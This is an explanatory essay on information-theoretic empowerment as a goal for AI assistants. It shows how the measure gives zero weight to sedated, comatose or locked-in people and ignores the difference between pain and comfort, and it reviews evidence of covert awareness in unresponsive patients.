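# Empowerment objectives and moral patients: when an AI's goal measures the capacity to act

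## What empowerment measures and what a moral patient is

Empowerment uses information theory to measure how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Researchers first used it to give robots and simulated animals a drive of their own. Some of them have since proposed it as a goal for machines that help people. Such an assistant would act to increase the influence that the people around it have over their surroundings.

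The proposal runs into difficulty with people who can do very little. A healthy woman at home on a free afternoon can put the kettle on, ring a friend, go out or stay in her chair. Each choice makes the next hour different, so she scores high. A man under deep sedation in an intensive care unit chooses no movements, and nothing in the next hour depends on what he decides, so he scores zero or very close to it. The staff may still catch an infection or miss it, and they may keep him comfortable or fail to, but the measure counts only the influence a person has, not what happens to them. Most people would think that what happens to him in that hour matters as much as what happens to her.

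His score follows directly from the definition, which rests on a few ideas from information theory.

### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such answers can distinguish four possibilities, and three can distinguish eight. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log2 N bits, where log2 N is the number of times you double 1 to reach N. If some possibilities are likelier than others, the answer carries less information, because you could already make a good guess. The general measure of this information is entropy, written H. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), a survey of the field, describes it as the average surprise at seeing the outcome.

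Mutual information is the amount that one thing tells an observer about another. For two uncertain quantities X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the uncertainty about Y to begin with, minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose X is the position of a light switch, Y is whether the lamp is on, and somebody sets the switch up or down with equal probability. If the switch works, the lamp starts out as one bit of uncertainty and none remains once the position is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. With a worn switch that produces the wrong result one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information falls to 0.53. If the wire is cut it is zero, however often anyone flips the switch.

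Mutual information also depends on how people use the switch. Someone who leaves a working switch up nine times out of ten passes only 0.47 bits through it, because an observer could usually have guessed the lamp's state. Engineers wanted a number that described the line itself, regardless of what its users sent, so they defined channel capacity as the highest mutual information that any pattern of use could achieve. The working switch has a capacity of 1 bit, even if someone usually leaves it up.

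Mutual information is symmetric, and it can be high between an action and an outcome even when neither influences the other. If a man takes his umbrella whenever the forecast is bad, his action carries plenty of information about whether the pavements will be wet, but it doesn't cause the rain. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by intervention, that is, by what would follow if something set the action independently of the circumstances that normally prompt it. Setting the man's action in this way would have no effect on the pavements, so the capacity is zero.

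### The 2005 formula

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. The agent's actions are the signal that goes in, and its own later sensor readings are the signal that comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over p(a).

A is a sequence of n actions starting now, and S is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later. The number n is the horizon, the length of time over which consequences count. p(a) assigns a probability to each sequence, and "max" means using the p(a) that gives the most information. The action channel, p(s | a), is a table that lists how likely each later sensor reading is for every sequence of actions. The agent's limbs, illness, furniture and luck affect the calculation only through this table. The result is in bits and is zero when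 the agent has no control over what it senses.

The table can change from moment to moment, so empowerment belongs to an agent in a particular situation. The same woman has less empowerment when she is locked in a cupboard. Empowerment measures only what she could do. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe the maximizing pattern of actions as a way to score the state, not a prediction of what the human will do. An agent that seeks empowerment may well prefer a position from which it could jump off a cliff, as long as it never has to jump.

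When every action has exactly one outcome the formula becomes a count. No uncertainty remains about the outcome once the action is known, the best pattern of use spreads itself evenly over everything within reach, and

E = log2 (number of distinguishable outcomes).

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin and his colleagues, works through an example. An agent on an endless square grid can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits), and in five steps 61 (5.93 bits). Only distinct outcomes count, so ten routes to the same cell add no more than one. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that an agent has no control whatsoever if it has a hundred different actions that all lead to the same perceived result.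 When outcomes are partly random, counting them is not enough, and a computer has to search for the best pattern of actions, usually with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

Suppose the woman at home can reach eight distinguishable situations over the next half hour. Her score is log2 8, or 3 bits. The sedated man can only lie there, so his score is log2 1, or 0 bits. His next half hour is uncertain, but this doesn't raise his score because the uncertainty does not depend on anything he does.

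The 2005 definition counts only effects that the agent can sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the definition's inventors thought this control should not count if the patient never perceives the result. The researchers also add a pushable box to the grid. If the agent can see the box, its five-step score rises to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the same cell with the box in a different place is now a different outcome. If the agent cannot see the box, the score stays at 5.93 bits everywhere.

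Later work has mostly defined the channel's output as the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) uses the next state of the environment, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe even the 2005 measure as the capacity from actions to future states. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) covers both cases with one formula, in which a "sensor" selects the parts of the state that count, up to the whole state. A reading taken from the state cannot carry more information about the actions than the state does, so moving from sensors to states can raise a score but never lower it. For example, it raises the score of a person who can press a button but cannot perceive what the button does. Both versions give zero for a person who perceives everything but cannot act.

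### Effective empowerment

Channel capacity is hard to compute for real people, partly because nobody has data on how they would act if they followed the pattern of actions that would maximize this information. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore drop the maximum. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the information that a person's actions carry about future states when the person and the assistant behave as they normally do. At each moment, they take the mutual information between the person's current action and the state a random number of steps ahead, then add these amounts up over time, giving later ones less weight.

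Capacity measures how much information a person's actions could carry, while effective empowerment measures how much her actual behaviour carries. If the woman with eight options spends every afternoon in her chair, her capacity remains 3 bits, but her effective empowerment is zero because a fully predictable action carries no information. If she tosses a coin to choose between the chair and a walk, her effective empowerment is 1 bit. For any given channel, effective empowerment cannot exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all possible patterns of behaviour, including the actual one. Switching from capacity to effective empowerment can therefore reduce a person's score to zero, but it cannot raise a score that is already zero.

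For most people, the second measure is arguably the more sensible guide to what help is worth giving, because it leaves out options they never use. But it gives the same result for people who cannot act and people who can but seldom do, whether from habit, illness or contentment.

### From a robot's own drive to a goal for helping people

Klyubin and his colleagues developed empowerment as a general-purpose utility function that an animal or robot could follow when it had no particular task, not as a theory of what is good for people. They noticed that a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank can all do more than they otherwise could, and they summed up their advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The measure was convenient because nobody had to specify a task or a reward.

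In this setting, a score of zero had a clear meaning. The companion paper of 2005 suggests modelling a predator by assuming that once it has eaten the agent, all the agent's actions have the same effect, so empowerment drops to zero. Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, which makes an agent that maximizes empowerment naturally averse to dying. This is useful for motivating a robot, because its designer doesn't have to add a separate penalty for breaking down. A difficulty arises only when the same scale is applied to someone else, who may have zero empowerment and still be alive.

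*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) extended empowerment to other people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, but to follow them a robot would have to understand words such as "harm". Salge and Polani proposed that the robot compute channel capacities instead. In place of Asimov's first law, it would choose its own actions to maximize the human's empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the human's senses. They noted that the robot must pick out the human in its surroundings, model what that human can do and perceive, and use a time horizon long enough to notice harm that comes late. They did not offer the scheme as a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots.

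Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a method for training assistants and tested it with human users. Their assistant's reward combines the ordinary demands of the job, such as avoiding collisions, with an estimate of the person's empowerment multiplied by a constant. Myers and colleagues later replaced that estimate with effective empowerment, which a neural network can learn from observed behaviour, and this let the method handle larger problems.

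Empowerment attracted all of them because the assistant doesn't need to know what anybody wants. The usual alternative is to infer a person's goal from her behaviour and then help with it, which goes wrong when people act clumsily, change their minds or want something that was not on the assistant's list of candidates. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that infers goals opens B by mistake. A robot that uses empowerment opens both B and C without knowing where she is going. It leaves A shut because she would not fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

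Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions and over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on how well people do on average by their own goals, whatever those are. The conditions describe a fairly capable person. Her goals might lie anywhere in the space of possible states, she could reach any of those states given unlimited time, and she tends to choose actions that serve her goal. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a sedated intensive care patient. The paper compares a good assistant to a parent who prepares a child to make decisions that count, but in the first months of a child's life, parents mostly provide food, warmth and comfort.

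Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also want to avoid guessing people's goals, but they object that channel capacity has no clear connection with achieving them. They instead use their own measure, individual power, which depends on how many possible goals a person could achieve and how reliably.

### Moral agents and moral patients

A moral agent is a being that can act for reasons and be held responsible for what it does. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, whether or not it can act or bear responsibility. "Patient" here has its older sense of one who undergoes something. Most adults are both agents and patients. A newborn is only a moral patient, since we think it wrong to let her go hungry but don't blame her for crying at night.

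A being has moral status when others owe it consideration for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* notes that philosophers use the term in more than one way. Many treat moral status as a threshold, so that all beings who reach it have the same status, however far they exceed it. Some add that a being can make moral claims on others only if others can make moral claims on it. The entry points out that this condition would exclude infants, young children, and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Another approach bases moral status on the capacity to be in states that are good or bad for oneself, such as pleasure and pain. A being with that capacity has an interest in being in some states and avoiding others, and it can have moral claims on others even if they have none on it.

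Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Many philosophers think it is enough to make a being a moral patient, though they disagree about whether it is necessary and what else might be enough. The sedated man is an easier case than most in that dispute. He was a moral agent last week and with luck will be one again next week, and only an unusual theory would hold that he lost his moral status when he was sedated.

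The empowerment literature uses "agent" in a different sense, to mean anything that has actions and sensors, including a bacterium. A robot vacuum cleaner in the middle of an open floor, with the same five moves as the agent on the grid, scores 2.32 bits over one step, which is more than the sedated man and not much less than the woman in her chair. Nobody in this literature concludes from such scores that vacuum cleaners matter more than patients. Empowerment was never meant to determine who has moral status, and its defenders can reasonably reply that they measure what is good for people and leave others to decide which beings are owed anything.

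That reply is sound but limited, and it requires keeping three questions separate. First, the designer of an assistant that serves more than one person has to decide who is counted, which could be the registered users, everyone in the building, all humans, or animals too. In practice, the software that Salge and Polani's robot uses to detect humans determines whom it counts. Heitzig and Potham expect disputes over who counts as human once such systems operate on a large scale. Second, the designer has to decide how much each person counts, and might weigh everyone equally or give more weight to those with least. Heitzig and Potham observe that the earlier empowerment literature does not address how to aggregate across several people, and much of their own paper is about this. Third, the designer has to decide what to measure for each person, which might be channel capacity, effective empowerment,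 individual power or something unrelated to action.

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant multiplies each person's measured score by a weight and adds up the results. If the woman and the sedated man each have a weight of 1, the total is 3 + 0 = 3 bits. Raising the man's weight to 100 leaves the total at 3, because his score is zero. The assistant chooses by comparing where its options lead, so if his score is zero under all of them, his contribution to the total is the same whether the assistant treats his pain or ignores it. Neither including him nor raising his weight changes this, because the quantity measured for him does not register anything that happens to him.

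## How the measure scores people who can act very little

Many people come somewhere between the healthy woman and the sedated man. A baby can cry, and someone in the late stages of a paralysing disease may be able to twitch one cheek. To compare their scores, we can imagine each person spending ten minutes in the same room. An observer then looks at the room and the person in it. The score is the most information that the person's actions could carry about what the observer finds. The room is an invented example that does not come from the empowerment papers, but the calculations are the standard ones for channel capacity.

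### Four people in one room

A healthy adult can change the room in many ways. Suppose she can bring about 64 states that the observer can tell apart, each of them reliably. Six things with two positions each would be enough: the light, the window, the door, the radio, the heater and the curtains. Her score is

log2 64 = 6 bits.

A paralysed man has one switch, which he presses with his cheek to turn on a lamp. He can bring about two states, lamp on and lamp off, so his score is log2 2 = 1 bit. Improving the switch could not raise his score because, as Heitzig and Potham note, capacity never exceeds log2 k when there are k possible outcomes.

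If the sensor on his cheek misreads him one time in ten, in either direction, his switch is no better than the worn light switch and he scores 0.53 bits. The missing 0.47 is the entropy of a one-in-ten chance:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log2 0.1 − 0.9 log2 0.9 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469.

An error rate of ten per cent lowers the person's score by nearly half, because the observer never knows which readings are wrong and so has to doubt all of them a little.

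The baby in the cot can cry or stay quiet. If she cries, a caregiver comes four times in five, and if she is quiet no one comes. Here the errors go only one way. A caregiver in the room proves that she cried, while an empty room may mean that she was quiet or that nobody heard her. If she cries in a fraction q of such windows, a caregiver comes in 0.8q of them, and the mutual information is

I = H(0.8q) − q H(0.2), where H(0.2) = 0.722.

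When q is one half, this comes to 0.971 − 0.361 = 0.61 bits. The maximum is slightly higher, 0.933 − 0.315 = 0.62 bits, at q = 0.44. Crying a little less than half the time gives the maximum because the result of crying varies, while silence always has the same result.

Babies do not cry on the schedule that maximizes information. If a baby cries in one window out of ten, the formula gives H(0.08) − 0.072 = 0.33 bits. This is a one-window version of her effective empowerment, which depends on what she actually does.

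The sedated man still scores log2 1 = 0 bits in this room, and so does a patient in a coma.

These scores depend on where a person's actions are taken to begin. The paralysed man may intend to lift his arm as clearly as anyone, but counting the intention as his action doesn't raise his score, because his arm stays where it is. The forum essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that a safe AI needs only to empower people, discusses the same problem for an artificial agent with an unplugged output wire. The simple formula treats an agent as a box outside the world that can always send out any sequence of bits. The essay proposes that the agent learn what physical influence it has and treat that as its action channel. Applied to people, this approach gives a score of zero to anyone whose motor nerves have failed completely, even if their mind is intact.

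The essay also describes an error in the opposite direction. Some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive capacity calculation counts that wealth as within your control, even though you could never find the sequence. Similarly, leaving an unlocked phone in the baby's cot raises her capacity because some pattern of jabs would ring the fire brigade, although she doesn't know this. Capacity can therefore be too high for people who can move but do not understand what their movements could do. The baby's capacity in the example above is as low as 0.62 bits only because she can do nothing there except cry.

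### What people with severe paralysis can get across

Real assistive devices range from far slower than ordinary conversation to about half its speed. English speakers reach up to 190 words a minute, according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024). Eye-gaze typing, in which a camera follows the user's eyes across an on-screen keyboard, usually stays below 10. Cai and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a language model that expands the initials of words into a full sentence. Two users with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, entered text 29 to 60 per cent faster with it.

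Electrodes in the brain can do better. They record nerve cells while a person tries to speak or move, and software turns the recordings into words. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports a record speed of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000. For comparison, it gives 36 words a minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for natural conversation.

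This equipment can also work without researchers in the room. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. He averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two million words, and he kept a full-time job. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) reported on a different design, which lets people type by attempting to move their fingers on an imaginary keyboard. It reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

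A rate in words can't be converted to bits without knowing how predictable the words were, so most of these results have no direct equivalent in the room. The exception is a test in which Card and colleagues had the man steer a cursor to targets on a grid. They measured 2.90 bits per second, or 1,740 bits over ten minutes. Paralysis alone therefore doesn't mean a low score, because the score depends a great deal on the equipment.

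The rates are much lower for people who can no longer control their eyes well enough to use an eye tracker. *Auditory Electrooculogram-based Communication System for ALS Patients* (Tonin, Jaramillo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) describes four such people who still had small eye movements. They moved their eyes for yes and kept them still for no while a computer read out groups of letters and then single letters. The system could ask a question every nine seconds, which Tonin and colleagues put at 6.7 bits a minute. That figure counts one bit per question, so it assumes that the software gets every answer right. When the patients spelled freely, they averaged between 0.48 and 0.68 characters a minute, counting only the sessions that produced a meaningful sentence. One of the four later lost the ability to use the system, as his eye movements shrank over about a year until the software could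 no longer tell yes from no.

*Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) describes a man with ALS who had no reliable movement left, even in his eyes. With electrodes in his motor cortex, he learned to raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing how fast certain nerve cells fired, with high meaning yes and low meaning no. In practice trials before he began to spell, he hit the right pitch 86.6 per cent of the time, so his is a real case of the misread switch. If the errors were equally common in both directions, each answer would carry 1 − H(0.134), or about 0.43 bits.

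He chose letters by answering yes or no, averaging 1.08 characters a minute. Chaudhary and colleagues give the average rate as 5.2 bits a minute, with a range of 0.3 to 21.4. These averages cover only sessions in which he produced something independent readers could understand, which he did on 44 of the 107 days he tried. He asked for socks at night and for beer through his feeding tube, and told his four-year-old son that he loved him.

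At 5.2 bits a minute, the locked-in man using the speller scores 52 bits in ten minutes, more than eight times the score of the healthy adult in the room. This doesn't mean he has more influence than she does, because the two scores are measured differently. His is based on a long series of selections, while hers is based on a single look at the end by an observer who distinguishes only 64 states. If the observer also wrote down everything she said in those ten minutes, her score would be far above his.

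Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that makes the difference easy to see. They score the whole sequence of states in a window instead of just the last one, and the most a person can score is

T log2 |A|,

where T is the number of steps in the window and |A| is the number of actions available at each step. A two-position switch that its user can set afresh every nine seconds gives 66 full steps in ten minutes and so up to 66 bits. The same switch, read once at the end, gives 1 bit.

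Whoever applies the measure therefore has to choose how finely to describe what happens, and that choice can change a paralysed person's score from one bit to dozens. A finer description may also include an influence that a coarser one missed, as the recordings of single nerve cells did for Chaudhary's patient. But if a person's actions affect nothing, the score stays at zero, because a finer description only adds more things that they do not affect.

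### When every action leads to the same outcomes

That last claim follows from the definition, and so does a more troubling one. Suppose that the probability of each outcome s is the same number, p(s), whichever action a person takes. Learning the action then leaves the observer exactly as uncertain as before. In symbols, H(S | A) = H(S), and therefore

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A) = 0.

The result holds for every possible pattern of actions p(a), so the maximum over all patterns is also zero. The converse is true too. If two actions led to even slightly different odds, choosing between them by coin toss would transmit a little information, and the capacity would be above zero. A score of zero therefore means only that nothing the person can do changes the odds of any outcome.

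The proof holds for any values of p(s), whether they make comfort certain, agony certain, or the two equally likely. Two men who can neither move nor signal both score 0 bits, even if one has a working pain-relief pump and the other's has run dry. Some patients who show no response are aware, and if the second man is one of them, he may be in agony.

Under the 2005 version of the measure, a woman who will be dead at the end of the time window scores zero, whether or not her last minutes are peaceful.

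The baby's score can fall as her care improves. Suppose her father still answers four cries in five, but now also looks in on her half the time when she is quiet. His presence is now poor evidence that she cried, so the most information her crying can convey drops from 0.62 bits to 0.07. If he sits beside the cot for the whole ten minutes, she scores zero, the same as a baby whose cries nobody hears.

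This comparison assumes that the observer records only whether someone is with her. If the record also shows whether her father picks her up, and he does so when she cries, she regains part of her score because her crying changes what he does. The comfort of having him there all along still adds nothing to her score.

### When pain and comfort change places

People who can act a good deal run into a different limit. Suppose somebody renames the outcomes, giving each one a new name and no two the same name. Every outcome keeps the probability it had. Entropy is calculated from probabilities alone,

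H(S) = −Σ p(s) log2 p(s),

and the names appear nowhere in the sum except to keep track of which term is which. H(S) is therefore the same after the renaming. So is H(S | A), which is an average of entropies of the same kind, one for each action. Their difference is unchanged for any pattern of actions, and so is the maximum.

Exchanging comfort for pain is one of the renamings that leave the score unchanged. Suppose the adult who can reach 64 arrangements of light, window, door and so on is comfortable in all of them. She scores 6 bits. If she then gets a toothache that nothing in the room can relieve, all of those states become painful, but she can still reach 64 of them and still scores 6 bits. Likewise, a baby scores 0.62 bits if her cry brings someone to feed her four times in five, and she scores the same if it brings someone who shakes her just as often.

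Chaudhary's patient spelled out that he wanted the head of his bed very high when he had visitors. His communication rate in bits depended on how many selections he made and how accurate they were. It would have been the same if his family had read the message and lowered the bed.

Defenders of empowerment can answer that the measure leaves out what people want by design. Its appeal was that an assistant does not need to know anyone's preferences, and people who have control can make themselves comfortable. If a switch gives a man pain relief in one position and withholds it in the other, swapping the positions does him no lasting harm, because once he notices the swap, he uses the switch the other way round.

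The answer is a good one for him, but it relies on a comfortable state being within reach and on the person knowing how to get there. The woman with toothache has no comfortable state within reach. The baby who gets shaken might be better off keeping quiet, but she cannot be expected to work that out. An assistant cannot avoid the difficulty by looking at what a person's behaviour reveals about her goals, since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation is also unchanged by relabelling.

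### Why it does not help to record feelings

Perhaps the observer has been looking at the wrong things. A list of lamps, windows and caregivers omits the most important fact about the man with the empty pump, which is that he is in pain. The measure could include feelings by using the capacity from actions to the pair (S, F), where S is the state of the room and F is how the person feels at the end of the time window.

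The mutual information for the pair splits into two parts:

I(A; S, F) = I(A; S) + I(A; F | S).

The second part is the extra information that a person's actions carry about her feelings once the observer knows the state of the room. It is never negative, so recording feelings cannot lower anyone's score. It raises the score of people who can change how they feel without visibly changing anything else. For example, a woman who can press a hidden button for a painkiller gains one bit that was not counted when only lamps and windows were recorded.

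The man with the empty pump gains nothing. He can't influence his pain or the lamp, so every action open to him leads to the same joint distribution of rooms and feelings, and both parts of the sum are zero. The woman with toothache keeps her 6 bits, because the ache is the same whatever she does. Her record now contains the word "pain", but the formula uses only the fact that it differs from "comfort", so replacing the two words with 1 and 2 would give the same result.

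If the measure also records feelings, it can score constant relief from pain below relief that the patient controls. Suppose the painkiller works perfectly when the woman presses her button, and she is in pain when she doesn't. She can choose between pain and comfort, so she scores 1 bit. If a pump replaces the button and keeps her comfortable all the time, she scores 0. Many patients would value having the button, since some prefer a clear head to complete relief. But a patient who only wants the pain to stop loses nothing by the change. To count the relief in her favour, the formula would need a term that ranks comfort above pain, but it uses only probabilities.

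### A low score and a small possible gain

An assistant need not neglect everyone with a low score, because its choice depends on how far it can raise a score, whatever the starting score. On a logarithmic scale, people who can do almost nothing are often the easiest to help, since each additional bit requires doubling the number of states within reach. A paralysed man with no switch gains one bit when somebody fits one, because he goes from one reachable state to two. The healthy adult, who can already reach 64 states, would need 64 more for the same gain.

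| Person in the room | Score now (bits) | Change | Score after (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult with 64 states | 6 | 64 more states within reach | 7 | 1 |
| Paralysed man with one reliable switch | 1 | A second, independent switch | 2 | 1 |
| Paralysed man whose switch errs one time in ten | 0.53 | A sensor that makes no errors | 1 | 0.47 |
| Baby whose cry works four times in five | 0.62 | A caregiver who hears every cry | 1 | 0.38 |
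| Paralysed man with no switch | 0 | One reliable switch | 1 | 1 |
| Sedated patient | 0 | One reliable switch | 0 | 0 |

Chaudhary's patient went through roughly the change shown in the fifth row. For the first 85 days after the operation, the researchers asked him to use his old eye-movement strategy and to attempt or imagine movements, but found no signal they could use to communicate with him. On day 86 they switched to the tone, and he changed its pitch on the first attempt. By day 106 he was choosing letters. An assistant that maximized empowerment would have had good reason to keep looking for a signal, and it would have misapplied its objective if it had given up on him because his score was zero.

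The paralysed man without a switch and the sedated patient both start with a score of zero, but the paralysed man has something to send and lacks only a way to send it. A switch beside the sedated patient's hand would not raise his score, because he will not press it. Nor would any other device that leaves him sedated for the whole ten minutes.

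## Evidence that people who cannot act can still feel

A switch would be no use to the sedated man, but he might still feel something. What doctors expect a motionless person to feel depends on why the person is motionless. *The Role of Life History Questionnaires in Defining Individualised Goals of Care* sets out the usual medical scheme, which divides consciousness into arousal (being awake) and awareness (having some experience of oneself or one's surroundings). Both are different from the ability to move.

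### Coma, unresponsive wakefulness and paralysis

| Condition | What the person can do | What doctors think the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| Coma | Nothing on purpose, and nobody can wake her | Nothing, in most cases |
| Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | Opens her eyes and moves by reflex | Nothing, if the diagnosis is right |
| Minimally conscious state, "minus" | Sometimes follows an object with her eyes, but obeys no commands | Something, at least at times |
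| Minimally conscious state, "plus" | Sometimes obeys a command or says an intelligible word | Something, at least at times |
| Locked-in syndrome | Moves her eyes or blinks, or in the total form nothing | Much what anyone else would, including pain |
| Deep sedation or general anaesthesia | Nothing on purpose until the drug wears off | Usually nothing or a dream, occasionally the surroundings |

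Most people in a true coma probably feel nothing. *The Moral Status and Welfare of Patients Diagnosed as Vegetative* (Graham, 2016) describes coma after a severe head injury as a period of unconsciousness that can last for days or weeks. For someone in that state, an empowerment score of zero misses no pain or pleasure at the time, though it doesn't indicate whether she will recover. A paralysed person who is awake and aware is a very different case.

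In unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the newer name for the vegetative state, the patient is awake for part of the day but shows no sign of awareness. In locked-in syndrome, most often caused by a stroke in the brainstem, the patient is fully conscious but severely paralyzed and unable to speak. In the classic form she can still blink or move her eyes up and down, but in the total form she cannot move even her eyes. ALS had left Chaudhary's patient in much the same condition.

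### Following commands in a scanner

Doctors usually tell these conditions apart at the bedside, by watching the patient and asking her to do simple things, such as squeeze a hand. A patient who hears and understands may still be unable to do them. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* points out that the failure can occur at any step between hearing the command and moving the muscle.

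*Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2006) describes a test that a patient could respond to without using her muscles. She was a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for the vegetative state five months after a traffic accident. The researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home while a functional MRI scanner tracked blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The two tasks produced different patterns of activity, and both matched those of healthy volunteers.

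Critics objected that the word "tennis" might set off such activity automatically. Owen and colleagues answered that the activity lasted half a minute, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word passes in seconds. The objection still matters for simpler tests. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who respond to commands from those whose brains process language but who show no evidence of being conscious of it.

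Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2010), in *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, tried the same tasks with 54 patients, some vegetative and some minimally conscious. Five could produce the brain activity on request, including two who had shown no sign of awareness at the bedside. One patient correctly answered five of six questions about his own life by imagining tennis for yes and his house for no. Nobody could communicate with him outside the scanner, but it is implausible that he was aware only during scans.

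Graham regards such results as conclusive evidence of awareness, because doctors already accept obeying a command at the bedside as proof of it. The results are less direct evidence of sentience, because a patient who imagines tennis when asked has understood the request and kept her mind on it for half a minute, which doesn't show that anything feels good or bad to her. It would be odd, though, if an injury removed all feeling but left understanding. *Well-Being After Severe Brain Injury* cites evidence that covertly aware and minimally conscious patients can still feel physical pleasure.

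### How common covert awareness is

The largest study is *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). Cognitive motor dissociation is the medical term for following commands in the brain but not in behaviour. Six specialist centres in several countries contributed results for 353 adults. Each had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a test in the scanner, with an electroencephalogram (EEG), or both. An EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.

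In the study by Bodien and colleagues, 241 of the adults did not respond to commands at the bedside, but 60 of them (25 per cent) responded in the scanner or on the EEG. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 paper, gives the figure for people diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness as "up to 1 in 4". That is somewhat too high, because the 241 included minimally conscious patients who already showed some awareness, for instance by following things with their eyes. The study's percentages imply that about 140 of the 241 were diagnosed with coma or unresponsive wakefulness, and that about 28 of those, or one in five, responded.

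Even the one-in-five figure cannot be generalised to all such patients. The rate among the 241 ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, which recruited different people and tested them in different ways. The patients who came months or years after an injury were those who had survived it and reached a hospital with research equipment. Those who responded were also younger and more likely to have head injuries than those who did not.

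The tests also miss people who are certainly aware. Bodien and colleagues examined another 112 patients who did obey commands or speak at the bedside, and only 43 of them responded in the scanner or on the EEG. The tasks require several minutes of attention from people whose alertness comes and goes, and the centres set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Some healthy volunteers fail too. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

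Correcting for the patients the tests miss requires assuming that the tests miss the same share of aware patients in both groups and never give a positive result for someone who did not respond. Under those assumptions, if the tests catch only 38 per cent of aware patients, a finding of 25 per cent would mean that about 65 per cent are aware.

Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, checked the second assumption. They rebuilt ten published methods for finding covert responses to commands and ran them on EEG recordings from hundreds of hospital patients who had been given no commands, so every positive result was false. Seven of the methods gave positive results for no more than 6.9 per cent of patients, but the other three did so for 14 to 23 per cent. On recordings of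 comatose patients taken about a day after cardiac arrest, the same three gave 12 to 27 per cent. Repeating a test increased the number of false positives. One method found a response in 14 per cent of patients after a single run and in 63 per cent after seven.

All three methods also detected genuine responses, so they still have some value. Gorenshtein and colleagues traced one method's excess false positives to a statistical shortcut that treated overlapping measurements as independent. After they corrected this, the method gave false positives for 0.8 per cent of new patients and still detected 93 per cent of the sessions in which stroke patients were imagining a movement.

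Some of the EEG results in Bodien's study may be false positives of this kind, because its centres used methods of the same general types. But 11 of the 60 patients who responded had only been tested in the scanner, so their results cannot be EEG errors. The one-in-four figure is rough because there are errors in both directions. The evidence for covert awareness doesn't depend on that figure, because it is hard to explain five correct answers out of six from one patient as noise.

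### Awareness during general anaesthesia

Anaesthesia offers a more direct test, because an anaesthetist can ask the patient to move and see whether she does. Many operations require a muscle relaxant as well as an anaesthetic. The relaxant paralyses the patient but does not make her unconscious, so if the anaesthetic is too weak she may be awake and unable to show it. *General Anesthesia* describes the isolated forearm technique, in which the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm before injecting the relaxant. The cuff keeps the relaxant out of the forearm, so the patient can still squeeze a hand when asked.

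A squeeze is evidence of what anaesthetists call connected consciousness, or experience of the outside world. In *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, Chauhan and Khan (2026) distinguish this from being able to respond and from having any experience at all. A dreaming patient is conscious but disconnected, and a paralysed patient may be connected but unable to respond. They also note that people given enough ketamine stop responding while the complexity of their brain activity stays near waking levels.

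Estimates of how often connected consciousness occurs differ widely:

- A meta-analysis that Chauhan and Khan cite combined 22 forearm studies, in which 34.8 per cent of 1,131 patients responded.
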